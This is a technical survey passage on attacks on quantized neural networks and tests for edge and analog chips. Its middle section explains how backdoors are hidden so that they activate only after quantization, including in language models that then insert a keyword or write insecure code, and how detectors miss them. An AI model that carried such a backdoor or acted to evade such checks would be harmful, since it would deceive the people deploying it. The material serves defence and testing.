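Protecting the high-precision parameters would take little extra memory because there are so few of them. They took up at most 9.7 per cent of the bits in the image and audio networks that Abumandour and colleagues studied. Applying the usual error-correcting code to them alone would add at most 1.2 per cent to the memory. Keeping three copies and taking a majority vote would add at most 19 per cent, and an attacker would then have to flip the same bit in two copies. Nobody appears to have tested either measure against the aimed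 attack.

Isolating memory is the more certain defence. Citadel physically separates the memory of different programs and uses 7.2 per cent more memory on average. ZebRAM surrounds every row of data with unused guard rows, which can take up to 50 per cent more. Abumandour and colleagues expect both systems to stop their attack, as they stop any Rowhammer attack by one program on another. A device that runs a single fixed program needs neither system, because it has no second program that could launch such an attack.

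### How far to reduce the bits

Designers commonly lower the bit width until accuracy drops too far. Kiselev proposed a stricter rule in 2026, boundary-aware stopping, which also asks whether the quantized network still decides as the original did. It tests each bit width on a set of sample images and picks the smallest one that stays within limits the designer has set for:

- the loss of accuracy
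- the share of decisions that change
- how far the boundaries between classes move, compared with the usual distance from an image to a boundary
- how much the boundaries change direction
- how much the boundary regions differ from the original ones on flat slices through the space of inputs.

If no bit width qualifies, the method reports the one that comes closest.

The distances come from the gap g between the two highest scores and the length of its gradient, ‖∇g‖:

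distance to the boundary ≈ |g| / ‖∇g‖

movement of the boundary ≈ |g after rounding − g| / ‖∇g‖.

If the gap is 0.6 and the gradient has length 2, the boundary is about 0.3 from the image. If rounding cuts the gap to 0.4, the boundary moves about 0.1 closer, a third of the original distance.

Kiselev compared this with a rule that limits only the loss of accuracy and the share of changed decisions. The CIFAR-10 row is based on a sample of 10,000 images, with only the weights quantized.

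| Data | Bits chosen without boundary limits | Decisions changed (%) | Bits chosen with boundary limits | Decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images | 4 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 6.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 3.7 | 8 | 0.8 |

On the full CIFAR-10 data, quantizing the weights to 6 bits lowered accuracy by 0.3 points but changed 5.3 per cent of decisions. Because gains and losses nearly cancelled, at most 2.8 per cent of images can have gone from right to wrong. In the other cases, the quantized network corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong label with another. The original network was only 70 per cent accurate, and quantization might have changed fewer decisions in a more accurate network.

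As one would expect, the changes were concentrated among the images with the smallest gap between the top two scores. Kiselev examined these separately and found that 24.5 per cent of their decisions changed. If this group was a fifth of the test set, as in the smaller experiment, it contained about nine-tenths of all the changes. A device could flag such images for a second look.

Boundary-aware stopping is most useful when a company has already validated the full-precision network and would have to justify every decision the quantized network makes differently. It measures faithfulness to the original, not robustness, so a quantized copy of a fragile network can pass and be just as fragile. It may also be too strict for integer-only chips. When Kiselev quantized the activations as well, all four bit widths tested (8, 6, 4 and 3) broke the limits on CIFAR-10. The check takes little computation,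 and on CIFAR-10 it used 2,000 images for the distances and 768 points on the slices.

### Backdoors that appear only after quantization

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network, usually activated by a certain pattern in the input, called the trigger. Some backdoors work only after the network is quantized. A company that downloads such a model and tests it thoroughly at full precision will still activate the backdoor when it quantizes the model for a small device.

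An attacker can hide a backdoor that works only after quantization because many different weights round to the same value. On the 4-bit grid with a step of 1/7, every weight between 0.786 and 0.929 becomes 0.857. The attacker can train a network whose rounded version contains the backdoor, then adjust the full-precision weights within their rounding intervals until the trigger stops working. A check of the full-precision model won't find the backdoor because the trigger has no effect until rounding undoes the adjustment.

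Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, tested two attacks of this kind. With 8-bit weights, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 still classified 90 to 94 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but the trigger worked on 97 to 98 per cent of the images that carried it. The language-model versions need no trigger. Gemma-2B, a small language model, inserted the attacker's keyword into 0.07 per cent of its answers at full precision and 92.9 per cent at 8 bits. StarCoder-1B, a code-writing model, produced secure code 49 per cent of the time at full precision and 2.7 per cent at 8 bits. Its score on a standard programming test rose slightly, so an ordinary benchmark of the quantized model would not have exposed the problem either.

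Their defence, QVec, changes the weights before rounding. If W is a weight and Q(W) its rounded value, it uses

W′ = W − α · (Q(W) − W)

and then rounds W′. On the 4-bit grid, a weight of 0.79 would normally round up to 0.857. With α = 0.5 it first moves down to 0.756, which rounds to 0.714. Weights close to a rounding threshold thus go the other way, and the backdoor depends on them going the way the attacker planned. In one 8-bit test, the trigger's success rate fell from 98.2 to 0.1 per cent, and clean accuracy from 90.2 to 88.8 per cent. The cost can be higher. In one 4-bit format, QVec removed the keyword from Gemma-2B but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 38.9 to 31.9.

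These results may overstate how well QVec works. Among the values of α that preserve accuracy, QVec picks the one at which the attack is least successful, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success. QVec also offers no protection if the attacker has tampered with the quantization software.

Quantization can also hide ordinary backdoors, which work at any precision, from detection. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) trained two image classifiers to respond to a small white square and tried five detection methods on them. Only one, Neural Cleanse, found the backdoors at full precision. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to a given class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. At 8 bits it found neither backdoor, although the trigger still worked more than 99 per cent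 of the time.

Neural Cleanse's failure at 8 bits probably reflects the software more than the 8-bit networks themselves. It returned a pattern of exactly the same size for every class of CIFAR-10. Pandey and Ye used a PyTorch function that normally converts only fully connected layers and does not pass gradients back through them, so the search may have had no gradients to follow. For their 4-bit test, they loaded the rounded weights into a floating-point network. Neural Cleanse then found the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier but missed the one in the CIFAR-10 classifier, where rounding had cut accuracy from 90.8 to 52.7 per cent.

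Pandey and Ye advise scanning the model before quantizing it, but that scan would miss a backdoor that stays dormant until quantization. Scanning both the original and a floating-point copy that holds the rounded weights is safer. The copy contains anything that rounding has activated, and it still provides gradients. Comparing the two versions' answers to ordinary prompts would also reveal the attacks on language models. A similar comparison would not reveal the attacks on image classifiers unless the tester knew the trigger.

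### An acceptance test for the finished device

Pandey and Ye also recommend testing the exact configuration that will ship, and this is good advice for every disturbance. Two processors can disagree on several per cent of images even when they run the same 8-bit network. A thorough acceptance test would have six parts:

1. Keep a full-precision control with the same architecture, data and training, and attack it with the same settings as the quantized network. It can run on a workstation. If both networks fail, the bit width is not the cause.
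2. Run a gradient-based attack such as PGD on a simulation of the integer network, with the straight-through estimator and rescaled scores. Add steps until accuracy stops falling, then give the altered images to the device.
3. Run gradient-free attacks on the device itself, within the same perturbation bound. At least one should need only the predicted label.
4. Transfer attacks from the control, and from a copy trained on the device's own answers.
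5. For an analog array, search for the worst weight deviation within the tolerance measured on real cells. Use more than one search method and several starting points.
6. Flip 1 to 32 random bits in the biases, step sizes and normalization weights, and compare the damage with that of the same number of flips spread over the whole model.

An image should count as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack on the input. If 60 of 100 images survive PGD and 60 survive the transfer attack, but only 45 survive both, accuracy under attack is 45 per cent.

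The comparison with the control should use the same images for both networks. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 30 survive only on the control and 20 only on the quantized network, a difference of one percentage point. If the two networks were equally robust, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 points, so this result is no evidence that quantization did harm.

These tests take little time compared with chip development. The worst-deviation search by Yan and colleagues took 20 minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet. A bit-flip test with 1,000 runs of 32 flips, and 1,000 images classified after each flip, requires 32 million classifications. A workstation that classifies 10,000 images a second would finish in under an hour.

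The designer should set the pass marks before seeing the results, except for tests that flip bits in high-precision parameters. Nearly every quantized network will fail those tests, as the networks of Abumandour and colleagues did, so it is more useful to check whether anyone could cause such flips on the finished device. If so, the device needs isolated memory, whichever network it runs.

### Testing every analog chip

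Digital chips of the same design should all compute the same answers if they pass their factory tests, so one acceptance test can cover the whole design. Analog chips differ from each other, and Yan and colleagues suggest testing the accuracy of each one intended for safety-critical use.

Testing a random sample of chips would miss most of the bad ones. If one chip in 10,000 is seriously inaccurate and a manufacturer makes a million, testing a random 1 per cent would find one bad chip on average and miss 99. Testing a few dozen would still show that a whole production run had gone wrong.

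Testing every chip is practical because the test can be short. Suppose good chips classify 90 per cent of images correctly and bad ones 60 per cent. With 100 test images and a pass mark of 77, the test would give the wrong result for fewer than one in a thousand chips of either kind. At 10 milliseconds per image, each chip would take one second, so a single test station could test a million chips in less than 12 days. Distinguishing 90 per cent accuracy from 87 would take thousands of images, so the pass mark should reflect the accuracy at which the device becomes unsafe.

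Even one test input may be enough to notice a fault. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, construct a special input for which a healthy network's output scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After programming, the chip processes this input and a monitor measures how far the scores have shifted. For scores that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the shift is

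½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is 0 for a healthy network and about 0.083 if the mean has moved to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.2. If the shift exceeds a threshold, the monitor reports a fault.

Ahmed and Tahoori report that a test using one special input detected every faulty network in simulations of memristor networks with up to 201 layers. An earlier compact method needed 16 to 64 inputs and access to the training data. The input takes up 0.0123 megabytes, so a device can store it and repeat the test throughout its life.

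The single input detects a shift in the scores but doesn't measure how much accuracy the chip has lost. Nearly every cell of a healthy analog chip is slightly off, so the threshold has to allow for normal deviation. The method also has to estimate a mean and a variance from the output scores, which is easier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with five. It works best as a frequent check that prompts a full accuracy test when the shift exceeds the threshold.

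Repeated testing matters because stored values change. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports simulations of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, an image classifier, was 37.4 per cent instead of 84.5, and that of the language model Phi-4 was 27.0 per cent instead of 74.4. Neither model had been trained for analog hardware, and the coarse converters caused part of the loss. Still, a factory test in the first hour would be a poor predictor of such a chip's accuracy a day later.

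### Analog and digital products in 2026

Buyers can already choose between digital and analog in-memory hardware. Axelera AI, the Dutch company behind the Metis and Europa chips, describes their technology as digital in-memory computing in *our story*. According to Moyer's *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge*, the in-memory part of Metis uses only digital logic. EnCharge AI makes the EN100, an analog chip for laptops and workstations, and advertises "robust, scalable, and precise analog in-memory computing" with 8-bit numbers. Mobility Engineering's *In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications* (2026) reported the EN100's launch in March.

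The published figures suggest that the analog chip uses less energy per operation. EnCharge AI reports up to 40 trillion operations per second per watt for its chip. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports 214 trillion computations per second for Metis at a typical power of about 10 watts, or roughly 21 trillion per second per watt. The two figures may come from different workloads, so the real advantage could be larger or smaller than twofold.

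A buyer of an analog chip also needs to know which part of it is analog. If the cells store the weights as conductances, the buyer should ask about write-verify tolerances and drift, and run the worst-deviation search. If the chip stores the weights as ordinary bits and only the addition is analog, those bits can flip, but the weights don't drift.

### A battery-powered camera with an 8-bit digital chip

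Suppose a security camera detects people with an 8-bit network on a digital chip that draws 10 watts, about as much as Metis. A 50-watt-hour battery would run the chip for five hours. If a motion sensor wakes the chip for 200 seconds a day, the battery would last about 90 days, not counting the power used by the rest of the camera. Protection that adds computation while the network runs would shorten this, which favours adversarial training because all its extra computation happens before the camera ships.

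The main threat to a person detector is someone who wants to avoid detection, for example by wearing a printed pattern. The designer should not rely on 8-bit quantization for protection, because an attacker who has the original full-precision network can defeat an 8-bit detector with barely visible changes to the image, as Costa and Pinto did. The maker should therefore protect the original network as carefully as the device, and should also encrypt the firmware that contains the quantized weights.

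Hiding the confidence scores helps less. Huckelberry and colleagues copied a person detector using only its predicted labels, and they estimate that collecting 50,000 labels would take 0.5 to 2.2 hours, depending on the board. Limiting the camera to one answer per second would extend this to 14 hours, but an attacker who has bought the same model of camera can wait. The researchers' copy was poor, so the designer should test with a better copy than an attacker is likely to have. The acceptance test should also include placing printed patterns in front of the real lens.

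Bit flips are a smaller concern if the camera runs one fixed program. The designer can store a checksum of the weights and biases, check it each time the chip wakes, and reload the network if it doesn't match. If the maker later lets customers install other software, the camera will need memory isolation.

For this camera, 8 bits is a sensible choice. Going to 4 bits would save memory, but the designer would have to repeat the whole acceptance test and would gain no security.

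### A medical monitor with an analog array

Suppose a wearable monitor classifies heart rhythms on an analog array and sounds an alarm when it detects a dangerous one. A bad chip is more likely to cause errors than an attacker is. High average accuracy across all monitors doesn't help a patient whose monitor has a bad chip, so the manufacturer should train the network with noise, program the array with write-verify and test every unit.

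A chip should pass or fail on its miss rate for each dangerous rhythm, not on overall accuracy. If dangerous rhythms make up 2 per cent of the recordings, a chip that misses all of them can still be 98 per cent accurate. The test should therefore include enough recordings of each dangerous rhythm. If a chip detects the rhythm in all 299 of 299 recordings, its miss rate is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The manufacturer should repeat this test a day after programming and again before delivery, and reject or reprogram any chip that has drifted too far.

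In use, the monitor can run the single-input test every hour. The monitor has only a few output classes, so the manufacturer must first use deliberately damaged chips to check that the test works with so few scores. If the test fails, the monitor should run a longer one on stored recordings.

The monitor also needs a backup to send inputs to when the array is unreliable, which could be a small 8-bit digital network. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) treats the choice between a chip with known errors and other hardware as a separate decision for each input. The monitor should not rely on the array's confidence alone to make this choice, because Yan and colleagues' worst LeNet had higher confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

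The digital network can also detect slow deterioration. If the monitor classifies one recording every ten seconds, it makes 8,640 decisions a day. Rechecking one in twenty with the digital network gives 432 comparisons a day and uses 5 per cent of the energy that full digital operation would need. If the two networks' results differ more often than they did at the factory, the monitor should switch to the digital one and signal that it needs service.
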